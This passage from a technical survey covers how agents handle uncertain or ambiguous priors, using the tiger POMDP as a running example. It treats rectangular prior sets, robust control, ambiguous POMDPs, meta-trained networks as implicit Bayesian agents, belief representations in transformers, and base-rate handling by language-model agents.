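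The objection is that the agent must sometimes act against its current judgement. It opens the door even though its belief might be only 0.78, because the plan does well in cases that didn't happen. Under the prior of 0.1 on "left", the first two sounds both come from the left with probability 0.09 and both from the right with probability 0.65. After two sounds from the right, opening the left-hand door has an expected immediate reward of 9.6. A critic can reply that an agent that has just heard two sounds from the left has no reason to care about that case, but a designer who is answerable for the robot's results over many games has reason to care about both.

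### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider change the set of priors instead, so that the agent never wants to revise its plan. They call a set rectangular if it contains every combination of the form

p = Σₒ m(o) pₒ

where m is one prior's prediction of the next observation and each pₒ is some prior's updated distribution after observation o. These can all come from different priors. The same condition must hold after every later history. They prove that an agent which applies the maximin rule after every history, and meets some standard conditions, is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. The agent can then plan backwards from the last step, using the worst prediction at each one.

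Any set can be enlarged to make it rectangular, but the additions may contradict what the agent knows. In the urn, the chance of "not green" is between 0.50 and 0.83, and the chance of red given "not green" is between 0.40 and 0.67. Combining these ranges freely allows any probability of red from 0.20 to 0.56, although exactly a third of the balls are red. The guaranteed chance of winning a bet on blue or green drops from 0.67 to 0.44, so the agent bets on red or green from the start. Its choices are now consistent, but only because it has given up the bet on blue or green, whose chance of winning is known. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in this example.

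The condition also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular.

For the tiger with priors from 0.1 to 0.9, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Lead before opening a door | Guarantee calculated at the start | Actual worst case over the original priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the maximin plan | 2 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
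| Plan again after every sound | 3 | 1.93 | 0.93 |
| Make the set rectangular | 3 | −1.89 | 0.93 |

The rectangular agent's estimate is so low because its opponent can switch to a different prior after each sound. If the agent could decline to play at the start and receive zero, it would, even though the game is worth at least 0.93 to it.

As with robust POMDPs, this pessimism suits an unknown that can change at every step, such as the chance of moving up in Epstein and Schneider's random walk example. Bovy and colleagues consider algorithms that assume rectangularity a poor fit for their problem, where the unknown model is fixed.

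### Discarding priors that predicted badly

Updating each prior separately never removes one for predicting badly, unless it gave the observations a probability of zero. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) add a test. The agent keeps a prior b only if

P_b(data) ≥ α × the highest probability that any prior in the set gives the data

where α is above 0 and at most 1. The agent repeats the test after every observation with the full original set, so a discarded prior can return.

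This prevents belief inertia in the tiger problem. Suppose the agent starts with all priors and α is 0.1. Once it has heard two more sounds from the left than from the right, the test removes priors that give "left" less than 0.07, and the lowest remaining belief in "left" is 0.71. With a lead of three sounds, the lowest belief is 0.95, so even an agent that plans again after every sound now opens the door. As the lead grows, the effect of the test approaches that of a minimum prior probability of α. With α = 1, only the best-fitting prior remains, and a single sound makes the agent certain where the tiger is.

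The test doesn't stop the agent from changing its plan, because a lowest belief of 0.71 is still too low for the agent to open the door after two sounds. Epstein and Schneider therefore build a rectangular set from the surviving beliefs, which has the drawbacks described above.

They also allow for features of the world that the agent can't learn. In one example, the agent draws a ball from a new five-ball urn each round. One ball has the same unknown colour in every urn, while the other four vary but always include at least one black and one white. Suppose 60 per cent of draws are black. The fixed ball may be black, with half of the other four black on average, or white, with three of the other four black every time. Without the test, the agent never rules out either explanation. With any α above zero, it eventually concludes that the fixed ball is black, but it still knows only that its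 chance of drawing black next is between 0.4 and 0.8.

They prove that, in the long run, all surviving beliefs concentrate on the parameter that best explains the observed frequencies. The theorem assumes finitely many parameters, a unique best one and frequencies that converge. At least one prior must give the best parameter positive probability, and every prior that does must give it at least some fixed minimum.

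### Penalising departures from a reference belief

A set of priors treats everything inside it as equally plausible and everything outside it as impossible. Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, use a single reference belief b instead, and an imagined opponent who pays a penalty for departing from it. If V(s) is the value of an action in state s, the agent calculates

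min over b′ of [Σₛ b′(s) V(s) + θ KL(b′ || b)] = −θ log Σₛ b(s) exp(−V(s)/θ)

The opponent chooses b′(s) proportional to b(s) exp(−V(s)/θ), which shifts probability towards states where the action does badly. When θ is small, the penalty for this shift is small. The table shows the effect when the agent has heard two sounds from the left and considers opening the right-hand door, counting only the immediate reward.

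| Penalty θ | Opponent's probability of "right" | Penalised value of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 0.22 | −0.9 |
| 20 | 0.88 | −32.5 |

Hansen and Sargent use two such calculations. The first takes the hidden state as given and lets the opponent distort what happens next, which produces a value for each state. The second lets the opponent distort the belief over hidden states. Each has its own penalty, so a designer can trust the tiger's dynamics while doubting the belief about where it is. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* computes both by solving two-player games.

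If the correct belief has KL divergence d from the reference belief, the formula guarantees that the action's expected value is at least the penalised value minus θd, so the guarantee weakens gradually as d grows. With θ = 100 and a correct probability of 0.05 for "right", opening the door is guaranteed to earn at least 3.6 on average, and it actually earns 4.5. There is no guarantee if the reference belief gives zero probability to a state that has positive probability under the correct belief.

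The opponent's beliefs don't follow Bayes' rule over time either. At 50/50, the tiger game is symmetric, so the opponent has no reason to favour either side. Bayes' rule should then raise the belief in "left" to 0.97 after two sounds from the left, but with θ = 100 the opponent uses 0.91 once the agent considers opening the right-hand door. Hansen and Sargent acknowledge this inconsistency, which affects worst-case beliefs about the hidden state but not about observable quantities.

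### Ambiguous POMDPs

Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, starts from a single belief about the state and a set of possible transition and sensor models. For each action, the agent calculates the expected future value h under every model, then combines the best and worst cases:

V(b) = max over a of {Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + β [w × lowest h + (1 − w) × highest h]}

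The weight w measures pessimism, from 0 for an optimist to 1 for a maximin agent. The equation has a unique solution. Unlike in an ordinary POMDP, V is not always convex, so an agent can expect to be worse off for finding out which of two beliefs is correct.

Convexity returns if, for each action, the same model is worst at every belief. This happens when one model's observations are a scrambled version of every other's. For example, if the listener in the tiger problem is between 75 and 85 per cent accurate, the 75 per cent model is always the worst, so the designer can use methods developed for ordinary POMDPs.

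Saghafian also gives an upper bound on the loss compared with an agent that knows the true model. The bound shrinks to zero as the models become more alike, but it is very loose. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.75, two models with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.84 give a bound of 1,296 points, although no policy can lose more than 440. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most one point, the accuracies would have to agree to within 0.000008.

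In a simulation with three states, three models and 231 starting beliefs, weights w between 0.6 and 0.9 led to smaller losses than either extreme. Saghafian averaged these losses as though each model were equally likely to be true. By that measure, a Bayesian planner with a uniform prior over the three models would do at least as well as any choice of w, and it could learn which model was correct. The ambiguous agent never learns this, because the equation recalculates which models are best and worst at every step. Saghafian designed it this way because the aim was to act well despite ambiguity, not to reduce it.

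## Trained agents whose prior is their training distribution

In the methods so far, a designer writes down a prior, or a set of priors, and an algorithm updates it. If a neural network has a memory and trains on many tasks drawn from some distribution, that distribution acts as its prior, even though no prior appears in the code.

### How training sets a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave the argument for a network that predicts observations. Training repeats these steps:

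1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw a task θ from the distribution P(θ), without telling the network which one.
3. Let the network predict each observation from the earlier ones, with a loss of −log of the probability it gave to what happened.
4. After a batch of episodes, adjust the network's weights to lower the average loss.

The loss depends on the observations but not on θ. A sequence x therefore turns up with probability P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ), and the expected loss is −Σₓ P(x) log π(x), where π(x) is the probability the network gives to x. This is lowest when π equals P, which means that the network predicts the next observation with probability

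P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past)

A Bayesian with the prior P(θ) would make the same prediction. Training never applies Bayes' rule, but the frequencies in the samples already match it. If the tiger is on the left in 800 of 1,000 tiger games, the first sound comes from the left in about 680 of those 800 games and in about 30 of the other 200. The tiger is on the left in 96 per cent of these 710 games, which is also the probability Bayes' rule gives.

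If the network chooses actions and trains on reward, its average reward over the training tasks is the value of a fixed plan averaged over P(θ). The policy with the highest average is Bayes-optimal for that prior. A network trained on the 800-to-200 mix should open the right-hand door after a single sound from the left. If the tiger is really placed at random, the network loses the 4.10 points calculated earlier for a prior of 0.80.

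In the tiger problem, training on reward teaches a network to listen first, but training on the actions of an expert who knows the tiger's location does not. Ortega and colleagues show that a network which learns to predict the actions of experts who know the task becomes a Thompson sampler. The tiger expert never listens and, with the tiger placed at random, opens each door half the time. A perfect imitator therefore starts by opening a door at random, for an expected reward of −45.

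The argument assumes that the network can represent the best solution and that training finds it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit problems, all simple enough that the Bayes-optimal solution could be calculated. They trained LSTMs, a type of network with memory cells, on episodes of 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost identical to those of the Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent predicting coin tosses needs to remember only the number of heads and tails, but the networks probably kept some record of the order too.

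*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) extended the result to sources that change at unobserved times and to transformers, the type of network behind language models. These older experiments support the theory well, but only for small problems with known solutions.

### Finding the belief inside the network

An agent can act as though it has a belief without storing one in any recognisable form, but in some cases it is easy to see how a network could store one. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear memory can track the exact belief, up to a final rescaling, if the state moves deterministically. While an agent listens for the tiger, for example, a single memory cell can hold the logarithm of the odds on "left". The prior sets the cell's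 starting value, so a prior of 0.8 starts it at log 4, or 1.39. Each sound from the left then adds 1.73, and each sound from the right subtracts 1.73.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for beliefs in transformers trained on hidden Markov models. One of these Markov models had three hidden states, and the beliefs an ideal observer could reach formed a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map fitted from the transformer's 64 internal activations to the ideal beliefs recovered the same fractal. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the fractal disappear.

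In a second process, many of the 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol, so a network that tracked only that prediction would merge them. The transformer kept them apart. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. (R² is the share of variation that a fit accounts for.)

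The starting belief in this theory is the stationary distribution, the share of time the training process spends in each state. It is uniform only if the process spends equal time in every state.

Among the follow-ups, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reported similar patterns in both recurrent networks and transformers. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found that activations in transformers and LSTMs fitted the geometry of exact filtering better than that of an approximation based on the last three symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moved closer to ordinary language by hiding an eight-state variable in a text corpus. A model trained on the corpus tracked the variable, but its belief was noisier than an ideal observer's.

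Those networks were trained on the process they had to track. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used six existing language models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language model had to work out both the process and its current hidden state from the prompt alone.

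Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. From the 15,000th symbol on, linear maps recovered the ideal belief with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When Balcells and colleagues overwrote the network's internal belief with a different one in the last third of the layers, the output moved towards the prediction implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. But by the 15,000th symbol the starting belief has usually stopped mattering, so the experiment supports the claim that the models update beliefs but gives little information about their priors.

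Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, are more sceptical. They tested 12 open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models. The ideal belief was again easy to read out, but the networks did not always use it. In OLMo-2-1B, a linear map recovered the belief well, yet replacing the activations had no effect on the prediction. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same was true of the first few layers when the process was slow and noisy. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the belief from a limited window of recent symbols, even where a longer memory would improve prediction.

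The two findings can be reconciled if old observations soon stop mattering, because a belief computed from a short window is then close to the full belief, and a linear map can recover either. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models predicted well. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on four representative processes matched that of a predictor using the last 4 to 11 symbols.

*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared ways of feeding a belief to a trained agent on eight tasks. The encodings that preserved the belief best were not always the best for choosing actions. Training an encoder for the task in advance often helped a lot, but it hurt performance when the encoder discarded the uncertainty that the agent needed to decide whether to gather information.

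### When the network departs from its training prior

A training set is a finite list of tasks, and a uniform prior over that list gives every other task zero probability. If a network adopted this prior, it could never learn a new task from examples.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether this happens. Each task was a list of eight hidden coefficients. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of inputs and noisy outputs, and had to predict each output. Training used M different tasks equally often.

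Suppose each task has one coefficient, a slope, and training included only slopes of −1 and 1. If the true slope of a new task is 0.2, a Bayesian with the two-slope prior becomes more and more certain that the slope is 1, because 1 fits the data better than −1. A Bayesian with a bell-shaped prior over all slopes soon settles near 0.2.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian whose prior covers only those tasks. It did as well as possible on them and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it moved away from that prior, and its behaviour switched somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more training data on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the prior over the training tasks, while above it, more data brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, which is optimal for a Gaussian prior over all possible tasks.

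The tradeoff was slightly worse predictions on the network's own training tasks. By the standard of the 2019 argument, the network had not minimised its loss, and it could learn new tasks for that reason. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold, and more or wider layers raised it, so the list of training tasks does not determine the prior by itself.

Limited computation can cause a different kind of departure. Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three states, so it had no new tasks to learn. It attended mostly to a few recent symbols, and its learned weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. This resembles the window planner described earlier, although the transformer was not designed to discard older observations.

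### Uncertainty about unseen environments

An agent can face hidden information at test time even if it could observe the full state in every training environment. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a guessing game in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. The agent sees a picture of a clothing item and guesses its label. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and tries again with the same picture, for up to 20 guesses. A correct guess ends the game.

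A standard reinforcement learning agent trained on 10,000 pictures to guess each picture's label, and it could guess again after a wrong answer. The picture determines the label, so nothing is hidden in principle. The agent learned to name one label for each picture and stick to it. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out.

Suppose the training data justify probabilities of 0.7 for "shirt", 0.2 for "coat" and 0.1 for "dress" on a new picture. The strategies then compare as follows:

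| Strategy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 6.0 |
| Guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities | 1.6 |
| Guess "shirt", then guess at random among all three | 0.9 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.4 |

The best strategy is to guess the labels from most to least probable, but the agent must remember its earlier guesses to do this. An agent without memory does best by following the square-root rule, which means guessing "shirt" 52 per cent of the time, "coat" 28 per cent and "dress" 20 per cent.

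Standard training can't teach elimination, because once the agent has memorised a picture's label, its first guess is always right and every strategy that starts with that guess scores the same. If training kept supplying new pictures, the first guess would often be wrong, and training would then reward a network with memory for using elimination.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the general situation as an "epistemic POMDP". The designer starts with a prior over possible worlds and updates it on the training data. Each test episode takes place in one world drawn from the posterior, and the agent sees its state in that world but not which world it is in. If the prior is right, a policy's expected reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward at test time. The designer therefore still needs a prior over worlds to represent what the training data do not determine.

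A policy that is optimal in nearly every possible world can still do badly on average. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99 per cent of worlds and loses 199 in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal with probability 0.99, but it loses 1 point per step on average, while choosing at random between the two loses half a point. The policy that is best on average can also take actions that are optimal in none of the worlds, such as listening in the tiger problem.

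To approximate the epistemic POMDP, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalized each policy for disagreeing with a combined policy. They tested this method, LEEP, on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels each. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat a standard algorithm, PPO, in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's performance on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started from, but LEEP's did not. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate a distribution over worlds.

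### Randomised training environments

Engineers who train robots in simulation often vary the friction, lighting or textures between episodes, a practice called domain randomisation. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that this amounts to choosing a prior. A robot with memory can learn to estimate the friction from its first few steps and adjust, while one without memory has to use a single way of walking that does well on average.

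The usual choice is to draw each parameter uniformly from a range, independently of the others. This makes several assumptions:

- **The range.** Values outside it have a prior probability of zero, so training gives the robot no reason to handle them. A network still does something there, but what it does depends on how it happens to generalise.
- **The scale.** A prior that is uniform over friction is not uniform over stopping distance, the same difficulty as with a vehicle's speed and travel time.
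- **Independence.** With ten parameters, only 11 per cent of simulated robots have every parameter in the middle 80 per cent of its range. Nearly all the training therefore takes place with at least one extreme value. Real parameters also tend to vary together, as when a wet floor is both slippery and shiny.

If the real distribution is known to be close to the simulated one, the earlier bounds on acting with a wrong prior, including the H²ε bound for Thompson sampling, limit the loss in performance. If not, the designer can change the mix of environments during training. Ortega and colleagues suggest making the mix depend on the agent's performance to produce risk-sensitive agents. When environments where the agent does badly become more common, training begins to resemble the search for a least favourable prior. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) alters the training procedure so that agents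 act differently when they recognise a situation as unfamiliar, which an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to do.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no separate belief state. It chooses its next action from the text of everything that has happened so far. A prior stated in the prompt is part of that text, and its effect depends on what the model learned in training about such statements. If they were often wrong in the training data, the model would be correct to discount them.

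Older results suggest that models give stated base rates too little weight. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 ignored them about as often as people do. In the tiger problem, this can lead to a large negative reward. Suppose the prompt says the tiger is on the left with probability 0.99, and the agent then hears two sounds from the right. The tiger is still on the left with probability 0.76, so opening the left-hand door has an expected reward of about −73. An agent that ignored the 0.99 would put the probability of "left" at 0.03 and open that door. *CogBias* also cites evidence that models neglect base rates less when the prompt gives them as frequencies, such as "in 99 of 100 games".

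*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a similar failure with a model's own prior. In one example, the model held a strong belief about a hypothesis and then received experimental evidence in its prompt. Its new belief was 0.51, as if it had no prior. Combining the same prior and evidence by Bayes' rule gave 0.74.

But *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found the opposite error. Every model it tested changed its beliefs by less than Bayes' rule requires. Larger models were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. An agent that made only half the correct update to its log odds would need a lead of four sounds to become as sure as it should be with a lead of two. The studies elicit beliefs differently, and a designer can't assume that a given model will err in a particular direction.

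Overconfidence about evidence can also make the prior irrelevant. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments with GPT-4o and a Claude model. In one, 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 per cent of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. Updating on such a ratio makes the other hypothesis certain, whatever positive probability the prior gave it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about the agents that companies now deploy.

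An agent's memory can cause the same problem with any model. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems turn noisy observations into definite conclusions before storing them. An agent that hears one sound from the left and saves the note "the tiger is on the left" has turned a probability of 0.85 into 1. When it reads the note in a later session, it starts with that certainty as its prior.

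One remedy is to keep the belief outside the language model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) updates the probabilities with an ordinary Bayesian filter and gives them to the language model as its only information for choosing an action. Its test problems include the tiger problem. The designer has to supply the transition and sensor models or have a language model write them, as Six and colleagues did in Pinductor.

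The language model that Six and colleagues used usually wrote deterministic sensor models, so a small mistake in the code could have given a real observation zero probability and ruled out the true state. They therefore give every observation a positive probability that falls exponentially with the observation's distance from the predicted one. In both systems the starting belief is explicit again, so a designer can read and change it without retraining the language model.
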